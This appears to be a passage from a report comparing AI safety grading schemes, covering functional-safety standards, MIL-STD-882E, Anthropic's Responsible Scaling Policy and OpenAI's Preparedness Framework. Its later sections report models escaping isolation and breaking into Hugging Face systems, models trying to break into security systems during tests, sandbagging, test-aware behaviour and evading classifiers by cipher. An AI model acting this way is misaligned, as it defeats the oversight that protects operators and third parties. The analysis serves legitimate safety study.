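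The successor to TR 5469 is TS 22440, a multi-part technical specification. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside functional safety standards. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of part 3, which contains examples. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development that October. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of class II software to requirements that are not yet final.

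Car makers have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), they use it together with ISO 26262 and, for functions with complex sensors, with ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a step in which engineers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI component. For an AI that estimates a battery's charge, a requirement might limit the error in cold weather. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what engineers should derive these requirements from, including the range of inputs the AI will receive and any weaknesses that appear once the cars are in use, so the requirements can change after the cars are sold.

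### Whether an AI function can have a SIL

Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train maker Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue that AI needs no special method for setting a SIL. In a hazard analysis, analysts already treat the control system as a black box and consider what happens if it gives the wrong command. The consequences are the same whether the system uses relays, ordinary code or a neural network. A nursing robot that carries patients needs a SIL because it could drop them. A driver assistance system would normally not need one if a person can always override it. In their view, only the assessment of the finished system has to change.

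Their proposed assessment treats the AI as a statistical model that will sometimes be wrong. The permitted rate of dangerous random failures, which standards normally apply only to hardware, would also have to cover the AI's mistakes. If a function is allowed one dangerous failure per million hours and its hardware accounts for 40 percent of that, the AI may cause at most 0.6 dangerous failures per million hours.

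They illustrate this with a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. The measurements for each group follow a bell curve, and the program applies a cut-off between the two. For a left object, the chance of an error is

1 − Φ((z − m) ÷ σ),

where z is the cut-off, m is the average for left objects, σ is their spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the cut-off is 5 units above the average and the spread is 1, the program gets about 1 left object in 3.5 million wrong.

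But the program has to estimate the average and the spread from a sample. If the true spread is 1.2, the error rate is about 1 in 65,000, more than 50 times as high. An estimate based on only a dozen objects could easily be that far off. The calculation also assumes a bell curve, and Braband and Schäbe stress that a developer would have to justify that assumption in a real application. A camera image contains millions of measurements, and nobody knows the shape of their distribution.

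Another problem with counting these mistakes as random failures is that a trained network always gives the same answer to the same input. If it cannot recognise a person in a reflective coat, the failure is systematic. Its rate depends on how often such coats appear, so a rate measured in one factory may be wrong for another.

The German ExamAI project reached a more pessimistic conclusion. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a problem with writing new tables of techniques for AI, with stricter ones at higher SILs. At any given SIL, the new techniques should be as effective as the existing ones are for ordinary software, but the standards give no failure rate for the existing techniques, so there is no figure for the new ones to match.

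Adler and Klaes add that AI could hardly meet the SIL figures even if they applied to software. A SIL 4 function may fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000, whereas typical classifiers get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong. This is a strong argument against AI at SIL 4 but a weaker one at SIL 1 and SIL 2, whose ranges include those error rates. Some models have also improved a great deal since 2022.

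Instead of tables, Adler and Klaes propose an assurance case that states every assumption. A safety case is one kind of assurance case. For example, if an infrared camera has to detect workers, the case must include the assumption that their clothing lets enough heat through, and the factory may have to restrict what they wear. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), also concludes that AI needs alternative safety arguments because its methods differ so much from those in the standards.

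The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Adler and Klaes do not show that a hazard analysis gives the wrong SIL for an AI function, and Braband and Schäbe accept that the existing assessment rules do not fit AI. The black-box argument holds for deciding how dependable a function must be, but it does not help prove that a neural network is that dependable. The bell-curve example shows how much an assessor would need to know to do so.

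### Accuracy is not a hazard rate

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy, far short of the tolerable hazard rates for railways. They give this as one reason railways do not use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. The gap is real, but accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct and a hazard rate is a number of events per hour, so comparing them requires more information.

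One missing figure is the number of decisions per hour. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* considers a system that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. To fail only once in 1,000 hours, it would have to classify about 99.999997 percent of the images correctly. This assumes that every misclassified image counts as a failure, which is usually too strict.

A detector that finds obstacles in 99 percent of the images containing them could be excellent or poor, depending on whether its misses occur together. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and its detector examines 50 images of the obstacle during the approach. If the misses are unrelated, the detector will practically never miss the obstacle in all 50 images. But if it can't recognize a grey rock on grey stones, it will probably miss the rock every time. In the worst case, it completely overlooks 1 percent of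 obstacles, or one in 100,000 hours. That rate is just at the lenient edge of SIL 1, and SIL 4 is at least a thousand times stricter.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. A false alarm stops the train unnecessarily, while a missed obstacle can kill people. If only 1 image in 100 shows an obstacle, a detector that never reports one is 99 percent accurate. A railway therefore needs to know how often the detector misses a whole obstacle under the conditions on its own line.

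### Grading by autonomy: MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E (2012), the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, does not use failure rates for software. It calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. The standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability for hardware, but for software it replaces the probability with a control category, which describes how much authority the software has and whether anything else can intervene.

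Take an unmanned supply truck that could run over a soldier. Its software could be in any of the five categories:

| Control category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing can reliably intervene in time | Steers and brakes alone |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene | Steers and brakes, with a separate laser scanner that can stop the truck |
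| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | Proposes each movement to a remote driver, with separate systems that can stop the truck |
| 4. Influential | Provides safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Suggests a quieter route to the driver |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and provides no safety information | Records fuel use |

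Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the worst accident to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the strictest. An accident is catastrophic if it kills someone, critical if it causes permanent partial disability, marginal if it keeps someone off work for at least a day, and negligible if any injury is too minor to do so.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
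|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2, the developer doesn't have to analyse the code, and at index 3, the code or the design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed the classification. If a project leaves index 1 work unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

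The truck could kill someone, so its software has index 1 when it drives alone. Adding the laser scanner moves the software to category 2 but leaves the index at 1. Giving a remote driver the final decision, with independent backups, relaxes the index to 2. If the worst possible accident were a permanent partial disability, the scanner alone would relax the index to 2. The standard therefore gives little credit for external safeguards when someone could die, whereas under IEC 62304 a good enough one can move medical software from the highest class to the lowest.

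The lower index for the remote driver is justified only if the driver can catch mistakes. Otherwise the truck is close to autonomous, whatever its category. A driver who has approved 5,000 good proposals in a row may approve the next one without looking, and a driver who sees only the software's picture of the road cannot notice a person missing from it.

MIL-STD-882E also has no equivalent of the technology classes in TR 5469. A timer with 50 lines of code and a neural network get the same index if they have the same authority and could cause the same harm. That is reasonable for deciding how much scrutiny each deserves, but the required work suits the timer much better. An engineer can check all 50 lines in an afternoon. The network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add the weights, so analysing it reveals very little about when the truck will fail to brake.

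## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels: from a biosafety model to safety arguments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company based the policy's numbered levels on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Eight revisions later, it still uses the levels to describe safeguards it has already built. For more capable models, it now calls for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of a fixed list of safeguards.

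### Separate grades for microbes and laboratories

Biologists grade microbes and laboratories on separate scales. A microbe's risk group, from 1 to 4, depends on how ill it makes people, how easily it spreads and whether a treatment or vaccine exists. A laboratory's biosafety level, also from 1 to 4, is a set of precautions. At level 1, staff can work on an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for any procedure that could put droplets into the air. At level 3, air flows inward through two sets of self-closing doors, and staff handle live microbes only inside cabinets. At level 4, they wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets.

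The risk group and biosafety level often match, but the biosafety level also depends on the work. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is in risk group 3. Under American guidance, a hospital laboratory may examine a patient's sample at level 2 if the procedure produces no droplets, but growing the bacterium requires level 3.

### One label for a model and its safeguards

In the 2023 policy, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both how dangerous a model was and how Anthropic had to protect it. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could provide some dangerous information, but little beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined. It promised to define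 the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

A single label works badly when a model is advanced in one respect and not in another. Under Anthropic's first definition, a model that could take early steps towards copying itself and surviving without human help would have been ASL-3, even if it knew nothing useful about weapons. Anthropic later decided that these early abilities did not justify ASL-3 safeguards.

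In October 2024, version 2.0 went back to two scales. "ASL" now meant only a set of safeguards, as a biosafety level does, and capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. This let Anthropic match safeguards more closely to particular capabilities. Under the 2025 rules, for example, a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher needed ASL-3 security and a written case addressing the danger that it would pursue its own goals, but it did not automatically need the ASL-3 restrictions on what users could get from it.

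The same rewrite made the testing rules less exact. The first policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would give warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of a dangerous one. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a requirement that Anthropic make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

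Anthropic published a list of its lapses under the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and in one area had not designed the tests to show the sixfold margin. It considered the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Missing a deadline by three days is a trivial breach but easy to detect, whereas outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a company has broken a rule that requires it to make a good enough case.

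A critical comparison, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, points to another loss. Containment in the 2023 policy covered both escape by a model's own actions and theft, although the policy did little about escape at ASL-3. The 2024 version covered only security against theft. Laboratory precautions mainly stop microbes from getting out, so in this respect the policy had moved away from the biosafety system it was based on.

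### What ASL-3 requires

ASL-3 consists of two standards. The deployment standard is meant to prevent misuse by people who use the model, and the security standard to prevent theft of its weights. Anthropic set out the requirements in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The examples below come mostly from plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 and described as non-binding:

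| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Map the ways somebody could misuse the model | List how a novice might get instructions for a weapon |
| Deployment | Build several layers of defence | Classifiers (smaller AI models) check each request and answer, and others review conversations later |
| Deployment | Have testers attack the safeguards | Testers search for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round the restrictions |
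| Deployment | Repair weaknesses quickly | Retrain the classifiers on a newly found jailbreak |
| Deployment | Control exceptions for trusted users | Vet an organisation before relaxing its restrictions |
| Security | Map the ways somebody could steal the weights | Include attacks through outside software |
| Security | Limit and record access | More than one person must approve access to the weights |
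| Security | Test and audit the protections | Hire specialists to attempt a break-in |

Multiple safeguards on an AI model, like the protection layers in a process plant, help only if they miss different things. If the user and the model communicate in a cipher that none of the classifiers can read, all of those messages get through. Unlike a tank's gauges, an AI model's safeguards also face opponents who look for a shared weakness.

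The standards describe results more than techniques. For example, testing has to show that realistic attackers are very unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Unlike the railway software tables, they let the company choose its methods and decide how much testing is enough.

### Activation without proof

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models, which had less knowledge of such weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

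This follows from the rule that Anthropic had to show a model was far from the threshold. Under that rule, inconclusive tests lead to stronger safeguards, while a rule requiring proof of danger would have left Opus 4 at ASL-2. Like Anthropic, medical software makers who must assume that a program will fail cannot use ignorance to justify a lower grade.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. Under version 2.1, the only insiders that ASL-3 did not have to withstand were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users sharing a jailbreak, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic arrived at it just as the standard was about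 to apply, and it needed nobody else's agreement to make the change.

### Why Anthropic stopped defining future levels

Anthropic had already weakened the idea of a ladder in March 2025, when it dropped from version 2.1 the promise to define the tests for the next level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model may become much better at biology while barely improving at evading its monitors. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

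The larger change came in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. In a separate post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it considered ASL-3 a success because the policy had pushed its staff to build better classifiers, the cost was reasonable, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. It had difficulty with the levels above ASL-3.

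Anthropic had difficulty measuring the risk that its models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results did not establish that the risk was high either, because passing a written test does not show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

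Anthropic also found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It still uses ASLs to describe the protections on current models, but version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy calls a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". For example, a list written in 2023 might have required a filter that attackers had since learned to defeat, whereas a requirement to show that attackers cannot get dangerous help remains useful when the filters change.

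The last difficulty was competition. The research organisation RAND judges that the strictest level in its security scheme is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could become less safe.

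These reasons support different changes. Trouble with measurement and long-range planning is a good reason to replace fixed lists with arguments. Only the point about competition is relevant to whether to weaken the promise to stop if the argument fails, and it would apply just as much if Anthropic had kept its numbered levels.

### The thresholds in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still referred to it as the latest version on 6 November. Its central table separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do:

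| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **Novel weapons:** a model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | A similar argument that also covers well-funded attackers |
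| **Sabotage:** an AI system has enough access and skill that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the system's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage |
| **Automated research:** AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, test the models' alignment, pursue ambitious security projects and get outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

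Anthropic calls the first two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. It expects to meet the industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. It does not commit to meeting the recommendations for the other two thresholds unilaterally.

Every three to six months, the company has to publish a Risk Report containing its own version of these arguments. The sabotage section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured as a safety case with eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in their goals that affect everything they do. Four supporting claims back up this second claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of the actual training, and tests of the finished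 models. Other main claims concern whether safeguards would stop the harm if a model did have bad goals.

Readers can challenge individual claims in a safety argument, which is harder to do with an ASL number alone. But the claims depend on one another. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, both the estimate of its abilities and the evidence about its goals become less reliable. The report lists this among its limitations.

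Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether an argument is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission. The trust can request an outside review and has to approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot block a release. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated research was very low.

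### Below the higher biological threshold

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached the biological threshold CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. Three weeks later, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, and that these weaknesses limit its ability to stand in for scarce experts.

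Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again judged it below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work on a research task with the model's help. One task involved viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

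Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Anthropic had not named a feasibility score or a number of days saved that would count as CB-2. The definition depends on replacing a rare expert, and a model could save a team several weeks without doing that. But if the company decides what counts only after seeing each result, it may never see an obvious point to act during a series of small improvements. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

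### A threshold met by expectation

The automated research threshold has a number, but it has been no easier to apply. Anthropic can meet it by replacing all its researchers with AI, or if AI progress is running, or will run, at twice the normal pace. In the policy's example, computing power and training efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years of such progress in one would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic must compare the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase.

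The July revision excluded the case in which AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. If other causes halved the pace of progress and AI tools doubled it again, progress would be twice as fast as without the tools but no faster than before, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define.

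In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR examined the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97. No measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought its evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

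On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for its share offering. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. One day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. The two judgements can both be right, because the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects. Forecasts have an advantage over benchmark results, which reflect research that is already finished, but Anthropic did not publish enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

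Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to do the work in the last row of the table, some of which was under way. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, nearly three months early, Anthropic completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system was meant to match or exceed the combined results of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. A full outside review is compulsory only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Because the decision was based on future models, it is not entirely clear whether that rule applies yet.

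### Whether the commitment became weaker

In version 2.2, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, its plans as a company have not included such a general promise. On a plain reading, the later commitment is weaker.

Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors in developing a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. In the most likely situation, a close race with some careless competitors, neither promise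 applies. Each company in that race could also cite the others as its reason to continue.

The best defence of the change is that a promise Anthropic could not keep would have been worth little. The company says it rejected the option of keeping the old wording and defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance would be easy. The new version at least requires it to report where its protections fall short of its recommendations for the industry. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing out that other developers' models are risky too, the board and the trust must approve.

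On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still opposed a halt to AI development but argued that companies should slow down at this stage, and proposed laws that would apply to all of them. The pause shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial cost that its policy does not clearly require. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also decide when to end it.

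## OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches a High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, while it was still rewriting the framework.

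### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition gives the size of the harm but no tolerable frequency, whereas a refinery's limit of one explosion in 100,000 years specifies both. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so two reviewers could agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a disaster each year and still disagree about whether to release it.

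OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if its risk meets five criteria. For biological weapons, there must be a plausible route from the model's help to an attack, tests must be able to measure the relevant skills, and the attack must be able to cause severe harm. The danger must also be new, meaning that the same people could not have done as much at the same cost with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

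OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. That list also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in tests, and the ability to survive and spread without human help. Even a large danger can therefore lack a threshold because the tests for it are poor.

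### The thresholds and their consequences

A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. A Critical capability opens a new route with no close precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help with known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human involvement |
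| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Does research at a superhuman level, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

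At the High level, all three categories require stronger security. The first two also require safeguards against misuse before release. Only cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, because a model that is good at hacking might get past the systems that monitor it.

In every category, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before one of its models reached that level.

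The 2023 version also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in how it carried out the policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the two remaining levels as thresholds that lead to specific commitments. A level that changes nobody's work is of little use inside the company, but a move from Low to Medium could have warned outsiders that a model was approaching High.

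*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the revision, finds the new structure more sensible but the thresholds vague. For example, the High threshold for biology could mean that a model enables 1 novice in 10,000 to make a weapon, or that it enables every novice to do so. The critique also calls for a safety margin. OpenAI accepts that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people may later find ways to get more out of it, but it sets no fixed margin.

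### From test results to a decision

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that is good at biology. Staff first run automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They have already decided what score on each test would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study.

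If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. For misuse, OpenAI might claim that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitors catch users who get past the refusals before they cause harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. One of these claims can be enough for a given route to harm. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

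The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one year at a time. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outsiders test the model or its safeguards only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it. The 2023 version promised independent audits of the results. The critic says OpenAI ignored this promise, and calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

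Accounts also differ on who does this work now. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company says the team remains.

### If a rival is less careful

If another company releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons and has hardly any safeguards, anyone OpenAI's model refuses can use that one instead, so OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements in that category if it has rigorously confirmed the situation and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are.

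The critic approved of the clause, since admitting publicly to relaxing safeguards is better than doing it silently, but did not trust OpenAI to keep its promise to stay more protective than its rival. Even a company that kept this promise could end up with weak safeguards if its rival's were weaker still. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition. If five companies relaxed their safeguards one after another, each could argue that its change added little to the danger.

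Even when OpenAI does not use this clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that rivals' models already pose whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The duty to make a public announcement does not clearly apply to that decision.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its previous models had reached High at most. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Like Anthropic when it activated ASL-3, OpenAI took precautions without having established that its model had reached the threshold.

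The announcement followed an incident in which other OpenAI models under test escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that sets safeguards by capability will choose safeguards that are too weak if it underestimates the model.

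OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

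Small detectors now check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to larger AI models to investigate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. A model could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI has to know how quickly the harm could happen to judge whether this response is fast enough, as did the car maker whose chip took too long to report a fault.

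On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) presents OpenAI's evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have been cautious in treating a few striking examples as enough to meet it.

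OpenAI judged in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
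| Tried to break into the surrounding security systems when given a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have about an 83 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and reviews activity afterwards, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. In the second test, zero in 100 attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of 3 percent. The critic objected in 2025 that such tests cannot provide strong evidence against the possibility that a model behaves well only during testing.

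The framework, read literally, required OpenAI to halt work at the Critical level until it had specified a standard for the safeguards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. While it was unsure whether Astra was Critical, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large run that it had paused. When it became sure that Astra was Critical, it also declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI did delay some work, and it described what the safeguards had to achieve, such as stopping attackers from using Astra against well-protected critical systems, but it published no pass mark that an outsider could have used to check its decision.

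### The framework that has not appeared

In August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment, and to take more account of future models' abilities and surroundings. It also planned to involve outside organisations. It does not appear to have published the revised version by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom posts from 7 October to 9 November do not include it, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is an overview of OpenAI's safeguards from research to release.

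It is too early to tell whether the thresholds themselves will change. The 2025 version is still the latest known, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal compliance that builds on it. OpenAI had expected to update the rules before a model reached the Critical threshold, but it did not.

### Safety cases for training

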